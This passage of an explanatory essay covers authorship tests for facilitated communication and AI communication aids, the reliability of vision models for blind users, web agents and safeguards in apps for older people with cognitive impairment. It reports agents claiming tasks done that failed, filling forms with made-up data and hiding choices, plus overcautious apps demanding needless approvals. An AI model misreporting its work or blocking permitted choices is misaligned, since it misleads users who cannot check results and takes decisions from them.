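Some advocates call message-passing tests unethical and argue that they make users anxious and so more likely to fail. Jaswal's 2020 paper makes the more interesting argument that people learning to use a letterboard might fail through inexperience. Speaking children get years of practice telling adults things the adults do not know, while letterboard learners practise on material their assistant already knows. If inexperience is the cause, practice should improve their scores, which researchers could check.

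Neither anxiety nor inexperience explains the most damaging result, though, which is that the typing so often names something only the helper saw. An anxious person might type nothing, or type the wrong word. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* accepts that these results show that assistants can influence the people they help, and recommends gradually withdrawing the assistant until the user needs nobody to hold the board. Katharine Beals, a critic of the 2020 study, also asks why the anxiety argument would not apply to the study's eye-tracking headgear, according to The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research*.

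In January 2026 a commentary by Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, called for more research, but not for more message-passing tests. They wrote that they knew people who had learned to type with an assistant and now typed independently. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2026), Barry Prizant, a speech-language pathologist, describes how he changed his mind about these methods. Beals and three colleagues disputed the commentary in *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026), and Jaswal's group replied with *Independent typers exist* (2026).

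If someone types on a fixed keyboard with nobody prompting them, no helper could be writing their messages. But this doesn't prove that they wrote the messages they produced with an assistant five years ago, or that other users write their own. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the commentary, thinks some autistic people may benefit from assisted methods, particularly those who go on to type alone, and wants researchers to use several research methods to identify them. He also calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy", provided that researchers test enough people to see for whom the assisted methods work. That condition seems right, since a method could work for a few people and still mislead the families of many others.

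### When the helper is a language model

Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, argue that AI devices would resemble facilitated communication (FC) when the prompt for a message comes from another person or the device rather than the user. They use casuistry, the ethical method of judging a new case by comparing it with a similar one that people have already judged.

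They give two examples, both simulated with ChatGPT. In one, the device picks up the communication partner's speech and answers for the user. The partner says that it is raining and mentions a pub crawl with a quiz, and ChatGPT replies that the plan sounds great. It has no information about the user or what she thinks of pubs. In the other, the model has a short profile of a woman who lives in Mansfield and likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produces chatty remarks about all three. The profile may be accurate, but if a carer wrote it and named the wrong football team, the device will present her as a fan of a team she does not care about.

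The comparison works well in some respects. Like a human helper, the model can produce a plausible answer, and listeners attribute that answer to the user, though nobody involved has to be lying. But how well the comparison holds depends on how much control the user has. Four of the Finnish children sometimes seemed to resist FC, by force or by kicking and spitting, and the staff kept using it. An AAC user who reads well can ignore suggestions, as Weinberg did with nearly all of his. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a user who understands and chooses a generated message from one who does not understand it, and they do not claim that every device with a language model would become "techno-FC".

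The analogy is therefore strongest for people who cannot read or follow the sentences their device produces. A young child may press "speak" under a full sentence because she likes the voice or her father's reaction. Someone who can read but is slow or exhausted is a harder case, since they may approve a sentence just to save effort. A picture test can detect when a model makes up content, but it is worse at detecting when a user approves a sentence because they are tired.

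AI devices are in one respect easier to test than human helpers, because developers can control what information the model has. They can remove the user's profile and the conversation from its input, run the device with nobody operating it, and repeat the test as often as necessary, whereas a mother who holds a letterboard for her son can't forget what she knows about him. The makers of these devices therefore have little excuse for not testing them.

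### A message-passing test for an AI device

Before each trial, a computer picks one picture at random from a set of four, such as a dog, a bus, a cake and a bed. The user views it out of sight of the device's camera, then reports it in their usual way. A scorer who does not know which picture the user saw reads the finished message and picks the picture that fits it best, guessing if none does. This keeps the chance score at one in four, even if the device can produce any message.

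The person sitting with the user should not know the answer either. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904, was responding to small changes in his trainer's posture. If the person beside the user leans forward when the scanning highlight reaches the correct answer, "bus", a pass is not evidence about the user or the model.

The developer should run the test under four conditions:

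| Condition | What the user does | What the model receives | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model off | Points to the picture or selects its word unaided | Nothing | Whether the user can do the task at all |
| Normal use | Reports the picture through the device | The user's signals and the usual context | A score above chance |
| No user | Nothing | The usual context, with no presses or with random ones | A score near chance, and how many fluent messages appear anyway |
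| Misleading context | Reports the picture through the device | A profile or conversation that points to another of the four pictures | Whether the message follows the user or the context |

In 20 trials, guessing gives five correct answers on average, and nine or more about 4% of the time. Nine is therefore a reasonable pass mark, if the developer fixes it in advance. The next table shows how likely a user is to reach it, depending on how often their messages lead the scorer to the right picture in the long run.

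| Messages that lead to the right picture | Chance of scoring nine or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 4% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 94% |
| 80% | Almost 100% |

A user whose messages get through 40% of the time, well above chance, will still fail the test more often than not. Someone with an unreliable switch may need more trials, spread over several days. Lucky passes also become more likely when a developer tests many people. If 12 users are all guessing, there is a 39% chance that at least one will score nine or more. Asking each user who passes to repeat the test with new pictures solves most of the problem of lucky passes, because the chance of passing twice by luck is about one in 600.

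The condition with no user is the one that human helpers could never provide. Ideally the device stays silent. If it produces 20 fluent messages and five happen to match, it has passed the test for leaked information, but listeners now know that it can speak fluently without a user. A score well above five suggests a leak, perhaps because the order of the pictures is predictable or the microphone picked up somebody naming them.

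Misleading context can serve the same purpose as Wheeler's mismatched pictures. Suppose a woman sees the bus, but her profile says that she loves dogs and her partner has just been talking about one. If she scores 14 out of 20 in normal use but only 6 with the misleading context, and 11 of the messages are about dogs, the model's prior is overriding her signal, a problem the developer would miss by testing only normal use.

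Some objections to testing are also good advice on how to test well. Users should first practise with pictures that everyone can see, so that they learn the task. Sessions should be short (the Finnish ones lasted 20 to 30 minutes) and stop if the person is distressed. The material can be more interesting than pictures of household objects. For example, a user could report what happened in a video clip, or what they had for lunch while the device was switched off.

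Consent to the test is also hard to verify. Wheeler's team asked the residents for permission through facilitated typing, but because nobody had yet validated the typing, they also asked parents, guardians or a committee. A developer has the same problem, because a model that may be writing the user's messages may also be writing "yes, I'd love to take part". The user should be able to agree or refuse without going through the model, for instance by choosing between two cards or by moving away.

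### What a pass or a failure means

Passing the test verifies only the content it measured. If the woman selects "bus" and the device says she loves taking the bus to see her grandmother, the scorer will pick the right picture even though the model added the affection and the grandmother. Scorers should also count the details that appear in neither the picture nor the user's input. For someone who can read, short film clips make a better test than single objects because they give the model more opportunity to invent details.

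Picture tests cannot check opinions, because nobody else knows the right answer. If a device reports that a man wants to leave his care home, his correct answers of "bus" and "cake" on a picture test are only mild reassurance that the message is his. Before anyone acts on it, someone should ask him again on another day, without the model and with the question reversed to whether he wants to stay.

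A failed test does not show that the person has nothing to say, does not understand speech or could not communicate in another way. One girl in the Finnish study got no useful results from FC but named the pictures correctly by speaking. A person who fails may also have been tired, bored or unsure what the tester wanted. Running the test with the model off as well helps to separate these explanations. If a user succeeds alone but fails with the model, the model is interfering, as the helpers did with the girl who had the teddy bear. If the user fails both times, the task or the controls may be wrong for them, and the result is weak evidence about authorship.

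After a failed test, nobody should rely on the device's sentences for consent, medical decisions or accusations against other people until there is better evidence, although the failure does not prove that the model wrote every earlier message. In the meantime, the device can go back to saying only the words that the user selects. Losing the device's full sentences may be painful for a family. Saloviita and his co-authors excused one child from most of the tests because the child's mother valued the facilitated messages highly and the school worried about how she would take more bad results. Whoever runs the test should discuss this possible loss with the family beforehand and have another means of communication ready to offer.

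Stephen Camarata, a speech and hearing scientist at Vanderbilt University, has proposed that scientific meetings adopt a standard protocol for checking the authorship of assisted messages and disclose it the way they disclose conflicts of interest. Makers of AI devices could similarly publish the results of their authorship checks for each kind of user, including people who cannot read.

### When carers do the interpreting

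People with profound intellectual disability often use no words, signs or pictures. They communicate through facial expressions, sounds, movements and changes in muscle tension, and someone else has to put their meaning into words. They usually cannot take a picture-naming test, so a carer's interpretation needs a different kind of check.

A communication partner can help interpret a person's message without distorting it. Griffiths and colleagues describe much of AAC as co-construction, in which the person and their partner work out the meaning together. In an example they adapt, a therapist talks with a child about a photograph. The therapist asks how the child was feeling that day, and the child selects "nervous" on the device. The child selects "me" when asked who the story is about, then "Mom" when the therapist points to another person in the photo. The therapist writes down everything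 the child says. Her questions shape the story, but anyone watching can tell which words came from the child. Schlosser and Prabhu contrast this with "other-construction", in which the helper supplies the message.

A carer who knows someone well may notice things that a stranger would miss, such as a particular hum that means he is in pain. But her knowledge of what is happening around him may also influence how she interprets him. If she has just put on his favourite song, she may mistake a slight movement of the mouth for a smile, much as the students in *Clever Hands* drew on what they knew without intending to. Agreement between two carers is reassuring only if they reached their conclusions separately. If both have read in his file that he loves music, the file may have led them to the same conclusion.

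It helps to write down what the person did before deciding what it meant. If the note says "Turned his head away twice when the spoon came" rather than "Doesn't like soup", other people can suggest that he was full, the soup was too hot or the light was in his eyes. They can then test these explanations, for example by cooling the soup or moving the chair. If he turns away from soup at every temperature but eats everything else, it is much more likely that he dislikes soup.

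A carer's skill at reading someone's reactions can also be tested blind. Suppose somebody films a man while he listens to 20 short pieces of audio, ten of music and ten of spoken radio, in random order. His sister then watches the clips without sound and says which was playing. By guessing, she would get about ten right, and she would get 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A high score would show that he reacts differently to the two and that she can see the difference. It would not show which he prefers, since she could be mistaking excitement for distress. To test his preference, someone could let him turn on each sound with a different movement he already makes, and see which sound he keeps on for longer. They would also need to swap the movements, in case he finds one easier.

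One trial should not settle the matter, because a preference may take time to form. A man who has heard very little music may not react to it consistently at first. Griffiths and colleagues similarly say that children who use AAC devices may need experience and repeated opportunities to work out what they think, as well as extra time to produce a message.

These checks matter more once software learns from carers. A model trained on a mother's labels for her son's sounds learns to predict how she would label them. If she tends to mistake his pain for boredom, the model will repeat her mistake, and its accuracy will look high because the developer measures it against her labels. A fairer test would use recordings with other evidence of what was wrong, such as an ear infection that a doctor found the next day.

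## Describing and acting for users who cannot see the result

An app's answer may be a blind person's only access to a label, a letter or a web page. Their difficulty therefore comes after they have asked for something, and rarely from having to prove that a message is theirs. A diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded this in daily life. Its 20 participants made 551 entries between October and December 2024. They photographed something, GPT-4o described it in one sentence, and they could then ask questions about it.

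### Good descriptions, worse answers

The researchers gave a description 3 points if nothing in it was false, 2 if it had one false detail and 1 if it had more. The average was 2.9, and about 92% of the descriptions contained no errors.

The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 549 that their photos could answer. The app answered 56.6% correctly and gave incomplete but accurate answers to another 6.4%. It gave false information for 22.2%, refused to answer 10.8%, and gave an irrelevant reply or none to the rest. Participants most often asked it to read text, and it gave false information for 54 of those 156 questions (34.6%). Excluding refusals and failed replies, 46% of the answers about text contained something untrue. The errors were easy to miss. They included the misread medicine dose mentioned earlier, a wrong cooking time and a wrong address.

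The study's design probably explains part of this gap. A one-sentence description can stick to what is most obvious in a photo, while participants went on to ask about small print and where things were. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings also made the model more likely to give a plausible answer than to admit doubt, but the study did not test this.

The participants' average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5 seems fair for the descriptions but too high for reading medicine labels. One woman gradually stopped cross-checking because the app kept being right. This is a sensible way to learn about a tool, but people learn mostly from the answers they can check, and a good record at describing rooms is weak evidence of how well the app reads a dose.

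### Guessing in newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, so 22.2% is not a reliable estimate of a current app's error rate. Newer models still differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by taking the factual questions a model failed to answer correctly and counting how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

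These questions test knowledge of facts, so the rates may be different for blurred labels. The rates also don't show how many wrong answers a user would hear. Suppose one model fails 10 questions in 100 and guesses on 60% of those, giving six wrong answers. Another fails 40 and guesses on 10%, giving four wrong answers, but it also declines to answer 36. The second model suits somebody with a sighted neighbour who can read the label instead. A person with nobody to ask may prefer the first for a soup tin, but is unlikely to for tablets. A developer should measure how often a model answers wrongly and how often it declines, using photos taken by blind people.

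### How people check, and why errors survive

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes six blind people's accounts of how they check an app's answers. One scans the barcode first, then sees whether the description agrees with it. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the app if it says "bottle" three times. A third calls a human volunteer when the app's answers about a document or money seem odd. They also check more carefully when the stakes are higher. One double-checks anything about medicine but doesn't care whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi.

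Some of these checks are much stronger than others. A barcode is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the label. Touch and smell don't depend on the model either, but they can't distinguish a 100 mg tablet from a 200 mg one in the same packaging. New photos help if the first was blurred or had glare, but less if the model tends to misread that typeface, since it may repeat the mistake. A second app can be a weaker check than it seems, because it may run on the same model as the first. A sighted person is usually the best check, but may not be available, and few people want a neighbour to read their bank statement.

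Errors also persist because people blame themselves for them. One of the six interviewees said, "It's garbage in, garbage out," explaining that bad lighting or the wrong distance would stop the app from identifying an object. This habit is hard to correct because the photo often is at fault: photos taken without sight are more likely to be blurred or badly framed. But a person who assumes the photo was at fault will take another instead of doubting the model, and if the same wrong answer comes back, it sounds like confirmation. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

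In the diary study, GPT-4o made such misunderstandings more likely by answering confidently even when the text in a photo was unreadable. Sakib and colleagues want apps to tell users whether the problem is the photo or the model. A user who is told "Glare covers the strength" can take another photo, while one who is told "The label is sharp, but the strength could be 100 or 200" needs a different kind of check.

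### Comparing several models

Checking with several apps takes time, so Chen, Iyer and Pavel automated it in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their program sends a photo and a question to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), three times each. Another model splits the nine answers into single facts, groups the facts about the same thing, and summarises where the answers agree, where they disagree and which details come from only one model. A user might hear that five answers describe a table top as marble, three as glass and one as wood.

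Fifteen blind participants examined nine difficult images. They heard a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. On average they flagged 0.53 claims with a single description and 2.24 with the list. With the combined version they flagged 2.62, which is 4.9 times as many as with a single description.

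That multiple does not mean they became 4.9 times better at spotting errors, because nine answers usually contain more false claims than one, and the counts include opinions and false alarms. Even so, most of the extra flags were justified. Across all participants, correctly flagged factual errors rose from 7 to 63, while false alarms rose from 5 to 13.

Disagreement between descriptions also gave people a better clue to reliability than the ones they had been using. When they had a single description, they mostly judged it by its amount of detail and its hedging words. One woman considered a chart description very reliable because it did not say "perhaps", although it was among the least accurate in the study. When people had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on inconsistencies. This occasionally misled them, as when one participant doubted a correct figure for Romania because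 only some of the models had mentioned it.

Participants' reliability ratings fell from 5.78 out of 7 for a single description to 3.93 for the combined version. Greater doubt was appropriate for these images because the researchers had chosen hard ones, but it would only waste time on an easy photo. Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 found the full list too much to take in through a screen reader.

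Comparing models is least useful for catching errors when they all agree, because they may have made the same mistake. Suppose each of three models misreads the dose on 10% of labels. In 1,000 labels, the first model misreads 100. If the models' errors are independent, the other two will both misread, on average, one of those 100 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), and all three will give the same wrong dose even less often. But if each further model repeats the error 60% of the time, all three will give the same wrong dose on 36 labels (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).

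The 60% is only an assumption, but models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

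None of these tests used photographs, and multiple-choice questions make identical mistakes more likely because they have few wrong options. But a single photo can also mislead several models at once. If glare hides the first digit of a dose, every model given the photo is missing the same digit. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to stop and check, but agreement is a much weaker reason to go ahead. To confirm a dose, the user needs another source, such as the barcode or a pharmacist.

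### What the user wants to find out

An accurate answer can still miss the point of the question. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed complained that apps describe a whole scene when the user wants one item: "I don't need to know there's a table there." Another wanted a short description first, with a "tell me more" option. In the diary study, a man who made clay sculptures asked many questions to learn how his work would look to a sighted person, while a professional athlete preferred apps that gave her more without being asked, so no single length suits both. *Beyond Alternative Text* proposes storing a very detailed description of each figure in a document and reading out only the part that answers the question.

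Relying on users to ask for details works only if they know what to ask. *Beyond Being Accurate* reports a study in which ten blind and low-vision people listened to scripted descriptions of 3D models, rebuilt the models in clay, and then asked for a change to the design. The descriptions gave them a fair general impression but not enough detail to specify a change, which often depended on features they hadn't known to ask about. Similarly, someone who asks an app for the name of the tablets in a medicine box may not know that the box carries a warning. The app can give the name and add, "There is also a warning and an expiry date," which takes two seconds to hear.

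An app should read doses, prices, names, addresses and cooking times exactly as printed, because the user will act on them. The app in the diary study sometimes read a label in full and sometimes summarised it, for no apparent reason. For a long leaflet, an app can start with a summary. If some characters are illegible, it should say so and not complete them. A model can fill a gap in print with whatever usually appears there, just as a speech recogniser does with an unclear word. If most boxes of a drug say 100 mg, the model is most likely to misread the one that says 200 mg.

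Whether the app asks for another photo should also depend on the purpose of the question. Half a label is enough to tell beans from soup, so asking for a better picture would be a nuisance. But if the person wants the cooking time and it is out of frame, the app needs another photo. The user must be able to follow its instructions without sight. Participants in the diary study suggested, for example, that an app could report that a receipt is upside down and tell the user to keep the phone still and turn the receipt. After two or three failed attempts, it would be kinder to suggest another way of finding out.

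The wording of a question can affect the answer. Chen and colleagues describe asking Gemini "Do they match?" about some clothes and being told that they didn't really. When asked "Do they go well with each other?", Gemini called the same outfit "a fairly standard casual combination". A question that contains the user's own guess, such as "This is the 200 mg box, isn't it?", may have a stronger effect, because it reveals which answer the user expects. The app can protect against this by first answering a neutral version ("What strength does the box show?") and then comparing that answer with its answer to the original question.

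A user's doubt can also sway a model's answer. One of the six interviewees liked being able to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", and hear the app apologise and say that the shirt was maroon. The model may have looked more carefully, or it may have changed its answer because the user sounded doubtful, and the user could not tell which. When a user challenges an answer, the app should examine the photo again and repeat its first answer if the photo supports it.

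### The "visual assistant" behaviours

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours that a model needs in addition to accurate descriptions, which they call the "visual assistant" skill. They base these behaviours on their participants' experiences and on earlier research, including studies of sighted people who describe things to blind people over video calls.

| Behaviour | What the app should do | Possible difficulty |
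|---|---|---|
| Neutral, factual communication | Say "a slice of pepperoni pizza", without "delicious-looking" | Some people do want an opinion, for example on an outfit |
| Adaptive communication | Agree on the length of answers, vocabulary and signals early on | The same person may want different things from different tasks |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Find out what the user is trying to do and report what matters for it | Asking about goals slows down a quick lookup |
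| Guidance on photo quality | Explain how to move the camera or the object | Repeated retakes are tiring |
| Comprehensive information | Offer a best effort with a caveat instead of leaving out uncertain details | It can encourage guessing |
| Contextual self-awareness | Adapt to the user's abilities and surroundings | The app may misjudge them |
| Privacy protection | Warn that an address is in view and explain how to keep it out of the picture | The user may need the address read out |
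| Openness about uncertainty | State how confident it is and suggest another way to check | Stated confidence may not match accuracy |
| Graceful hand-off | Refer the user to a manual, a specialist or another source | Help may not be available |

The researchers have not yet tested whether an app that follows these proposals makes fewer errors. Most of the proposals address complaints in the study. One participant, for example, called it "manipulative" when the app described a place as a "warm setting", because she wanted to decide for herself how to feel about it. The advice on privacy would have the app warn users instead of refusing, which leaves the decision to the person whose letter it is.

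The advice to offer a best effort makes sense for eye colour, which the app declined to describe for one woman, but it is risky for a dose, because people may remember the number and forget the caveat. For exact values, the app should report the characters it can read and say which it cannot. Labels such as "moderately confident" help only if answers with that label are right more often than answers labelled "unsure", which a developer can measure.

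One of the researchers' examples shows how easily an assistant can presume too much. To illustrate adapting to the situation, they imagine an app that notices the user is eating pizza and turns on its listening mode so the user doesn't have to press a button. A photo of a pizza is weak evidence that the user wants a live microphone during a meal, so the app should offer to turn on listening mode and wait for the user to agree.

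### Agents that operate websites

A screen-reader user can give an agent an instruction such as "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart" instead of going through a web page item by item. The agent's mistakes then have direct consequences, and the usual checks no longer work well. Sakib and colleagues point out that a user cannot check an agent's scheduling decision by taking three photos of it, and that a volunteer cannot help once the agent has submitted the form.

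Web agents could help blind and low-vision users a great deal. In *Morae* (Peng, Li et al., 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. In a follow-up comparison, they completed 40% of tasks with the agent, taking 42 seconds per task, and 25% with a screen reader alone, taking 217 seconds.

But the agent's reports were unreliable. It reported finishing 484 tasks during the week, but only 189 (39%) were correct. In 113 cases it had failed. In 107 it had left fields, such as the date of a flight, empty or at their default values because the user hadn't mentioned them. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one. When it bought the cheapest sparkling water, it did not mention that other flavours cost the same and had better ratings. According to the interviews, participants had been unaware of the choice in 95% of the ambiguous cases,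 although that figure comes from only four people.

Peng and colleagues then built an agent, Morae, that pauses at such points. At each step, the model checks whether several options fit the request or a detail is missing. If so, it collects enough information for the user to choose and presents the options as labelled buttons and fields that a screen reader can handle. In a test on 256 tasks, Morae succeeded on 65.6% of those that needed a pause, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent. On tasks that needed no pause, Morae did worse than Operator, at 44.8% against 55.5%. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed about three in ten of the points where it should have paused.

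The ten blind and low-vision people who tried both still preferred Morae. They completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks with it and 3.9 with Operator, and more of the resulting choices matched their preferences. However, they took 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator. One participant was happy to let the agent continue alone and suggested letting users set how often it stops. That setting would be useful as long as payments and deletions always need approval, because an agent needs to be more certain before acting alone when its user may miss its errors.

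Studies from 2026 found similar problems. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a computer engineer with very little sight using Perplexity's Comet browser by voice. On a government website, the browser filled in a form with made-up data without asking him. On a shopping site, it chose a product option without telling him he had a choice. During a long silence, he could tell it was still working because he could make out a coloured animation around the page and knew that such systems can take a while. A totally blind person would have missed the animation. He remained optimistic about the technology, but the study covered only one expert user and one product.

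The largest of these studies concerns desktop programs such as Word and Excel, but its lessons apply to websites too. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,258 commands from eight blind people over three weeks. GPT-5 carried out 52.5% of them completely. Newer models would probably do better, though the participants also withheld sensitive tasks such as banking and stopped trying some kinds of task after repeated failures.

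Another third of the commands ended partly done, with the agent completing 68% of the necessary steps on average. For someone who cannot see the screen, this may be worse than a plain failure. The agent sometimes changed only the font when told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14. When told to save a file as a PDF, it chose the right format but never pressed the final button. It also reported that Word had no custom margin setting, when it had just failed to find it. A blind user who believed this would have no reason to keep looking.

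Some errors occurred because the model relied on what it expected more than on the evidence, as in the tea example. When a user asked to insert a comment in Word, the model looked under the Review tab, where Microsoft's instructions place the command, although the screen showed it under Home. Relying on familiar procedures in this way contributed to 17% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts.

### What an agent should report

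Taken together, these failures suggest what a screen-reader user needs to hear, and when.

| Moment | What the agent should report |
|---|---|
| Before starting | How it understood the request, and any missing detail that would change the result |
| At a choice | The options that fit, how they differ, and which default it would otherwise use |
| Before a step that is hard to undo | The exact values it has entered, where each came from, and that it has not sent anything yet |
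| While working | A short sound or phrase that shows it is still active |
| Afterwards | What the page now shows, which parts of the request are not done, and how to check or undo the result |

Stating where each value came from would have exposed Comet's made-up form entries. Labels such as "your address, from your last order" and "date of birth, estimated" make it easy for a user to tell which values to accept and which to question. The final report should cover each part of the request ("Arial, done; size 14, not done"), because a blind user can't see what was left out when the assistant only says "finished."

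A report should also describe what happened, not what the agent tried to do. Morae plays a clicking sound when it selects a button, which is helpful, but the sound does not prove that the page accepted the click. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark of 225 web tasks. The agent has to explain each step in plain language and must not claim a change before the page shows it. In 43 tasks it also has to stop for approval. For example, it may fill in a payment to a contact but fails if it presses the final button. Gemini-3.5-Flash succeeded on only 44% of the tasks. That score may be slightly harsh, since the benchmark counts any departure from one recorded route as a failure, even a sensible detour.

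All this reporting takes time to hear. Interviews with eight participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues suggest that people want most of the reporting at risky or confusing moments. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said. Another sometimes wanted to know only where they were, what the options were and what to do next. The agent can therefore speak the result and the open choices, and keep the full list of steps where the user can read it if something seems wrong.

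People may also want to take over halfway through, which is hard if the agent works in a way they cannot follow. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu et al., 2026) contains recordings of eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing everyday computer tasks. The sighted group mostly used a mouse, and the other group mostly used a keyboard. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of the 60 tasks when unrestricted, but only 41.7% when limited to the keyboard. An agent that does a whole task by itself doesn't need that limit, but one that hands a half-finished form back to a screen-reader user should place the keyboard focus on the next empty field and tell the user which keys lead to the rest.

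## Helping people with cognitive impairment without taking over

People with cognitive impairment may need help making a decision as well as carrying it out. Supported decision-making means giving a person the help they need to decide, instead of deciding for them. An assistant can fail at this by leaving someone alone with a choice they don't understand, or by adding so many safeguards that the choice is no longer theirs.

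Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with mild (22 people), moderate (12) or severe (11) cognitive impairment. They interviewed 31 directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, a doctor or relative described how the person used AI. Participants used health chatbots, health-management apps, memory-training tools and companion chatbots, some of which combined a language model with fixed rules. Because the researchers recruited through clinics and relied on people's memories, the study shows what kinds of problems arise but not how common they are.

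### Five safeguards and their effects

The researchers found five kinds of safeguard in these systems.

| Safeguard | What the systems did | Benefit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on answers | Gave general information, expressed doubt or referred the user to a doctor | Fewer confident errors about health | Too little information for everyday questions |
| Required involvement of others | Asked for a relative's or doctor's approval, or sent them health data | An accountable person checks before the user acts | Users lost decisions they could make themselves |
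| Prompts that keep the user thinking | Asked questions and gave hints before answering | Users worked things out for themselves | Tired users gave up |
| Limits on companionship | Interrupted long chats and suggested other people or activities | Less risk of AI replacing human company | Some users found AI easier to talk to than people |
| Risk warnings and controls | Announced recording, warned about risky actions and let relatives manage settings | More privacy and oversight | Users worried about warnings they did not understand, or simply obeyed them |

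A 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, and the app required a face scan from a second person, probably because it treated the change as risky. A sensible safeguard would depend on what the reminder was for, which the paper does not report. Moving a reminder to water the plants needs no approval. If the reminder was for medicine, the app could have made the change, read out the new time and notified whoever helps him with his tablets.

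The same safeguard can suit one person and annoy another. Meng and colleagues report that when a 67-year-old man asked whether his dizziness was serious, the system listed several possibilities and suggested a doctor, which made him trust it more. A 65-year-old man was fed up with the same advice. "It always tells me to ask a doctor," he said, when sometimes he only wanted a general idea. An answer that explained the common causes and which symptoms need a doctor might have satisfied both men.

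Individuals also liked some safeguards and resented others. The man with the dizziness objected to consulting his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Step-by-step questions helped one man remember which drawer his medicine was in, but the man with the reminder found them exhausting when he was tired. Several safeguards at once can turn a simple task into a long one. One woman said "these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers," because tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people.

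The doctors had good reasons for wanting these restrictions. One was glad when a system admitted that it was unsure, because she feared that users would absorb wrong information and wanted to keep it from reaching them. Another explained that hospitals add human checks because these patients are more vulnerable than other users and because a doctor can be held to account. A third worried that chatbots would weaken already fragile relationships, so he wanted systems to push users away occasionally. Some users' accounts support him. One woman said she sometimes didn't want to stop talking to the AI, and a man whose doctor thought he was hooked on chatting laughed that his new chatbot would "push me away". A fourth doctor argued that vulnerable people need extra help to protect their privacy. That seems right, since one man heard that the system would record him but did not understand what this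 meant.

All four doctors took part in the study on behalf of someone with severe impairment, while the people in these examples who complained about restrictions had mild impairment. Both groups may be right about the people they have in mind. Problems arise when an app applies the same settings to everyone with a diagnosis.

### Why complaints fade

Almost all the participants with mild impairment described some conflict between safety and autonomy, as did many with moderate impairment. Such conflicts were almost absent from the accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn developers against concluding from this that the safeguards suit this group well.

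The researchers' method is one reason for caution. They drew conclusions about how people felt about restrictions only from direct interviews, and removed or reworded carers' claims about a person's inner state. This stopped carers from speaking for people, but it also meant that nobody with severe impairment could register a complaint.

A person with cognitive impairment may have lost the ability to notice or challenge a restriction. One relative said of a woman with severe impairment, "She just does whatever she's told." Her obedience could mean that she was content, resigned or unaware that she had a choice.

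Some people adjust their expectations. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry, but that he could feel himself slowing down and it was now "just right for me". This is only one man's account, but it is better evidence than a carer's impression because he was describing his own experience.

Lower use could also explain the lack of complaints. One relative opened the system only when there was a problem. Suppose a person with mild impairment uses an app for 20 hours a month and complains five times, or once every four hours of use. Someone equally dissatisfied who uses it for one hour a month would not complain at all in about 78% of months.

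In other cases, carers did the work. "We basically click for him," one said, and another described a doctor who checked each suggestion before the patient acted on it. The patient then had little reason to complain about confusing steps, because someone else dealt with them.

These explanations can all be true of the same person, but they call for different responses. If the man with moderate impairment likes short answers, the assistant should keep giving them. If a woman can no longer object, someone needs to look for other signs of what she wants, such as whether she pushes the tablet away or which of two versions she returns to. If carers are doing the clicking, a developer should ask them how much work it is. Following people over several years would help to separate the explanations. Meng and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they compared different people at different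 stages and could not see whether anyone's attitude changed.

### The arguments for risk and for protection

In 1972 Robert Perske, who ran an Omaha association for children with intellectual disabilities, published an argument against overprotection after visiting services in Sweden and Denmark. The paper, *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the term of its day), concludes that people with intellectual disabilities should have a "fair and prudent share" of life's risks.

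| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary life involves risks, and other adults are free to take them | Other adults usually understand the risks they take |
| People develop by taking risks | A person with dementia may forget a mistake before learning from it |
| Removing all risk damages a person's dignity, including in the eyes of others | Losing one's savings or being badly hurt can damage dignity too |
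| People who care for someone tend to protect them too much | Some protect too little, and an AI system can introduce new dangers |

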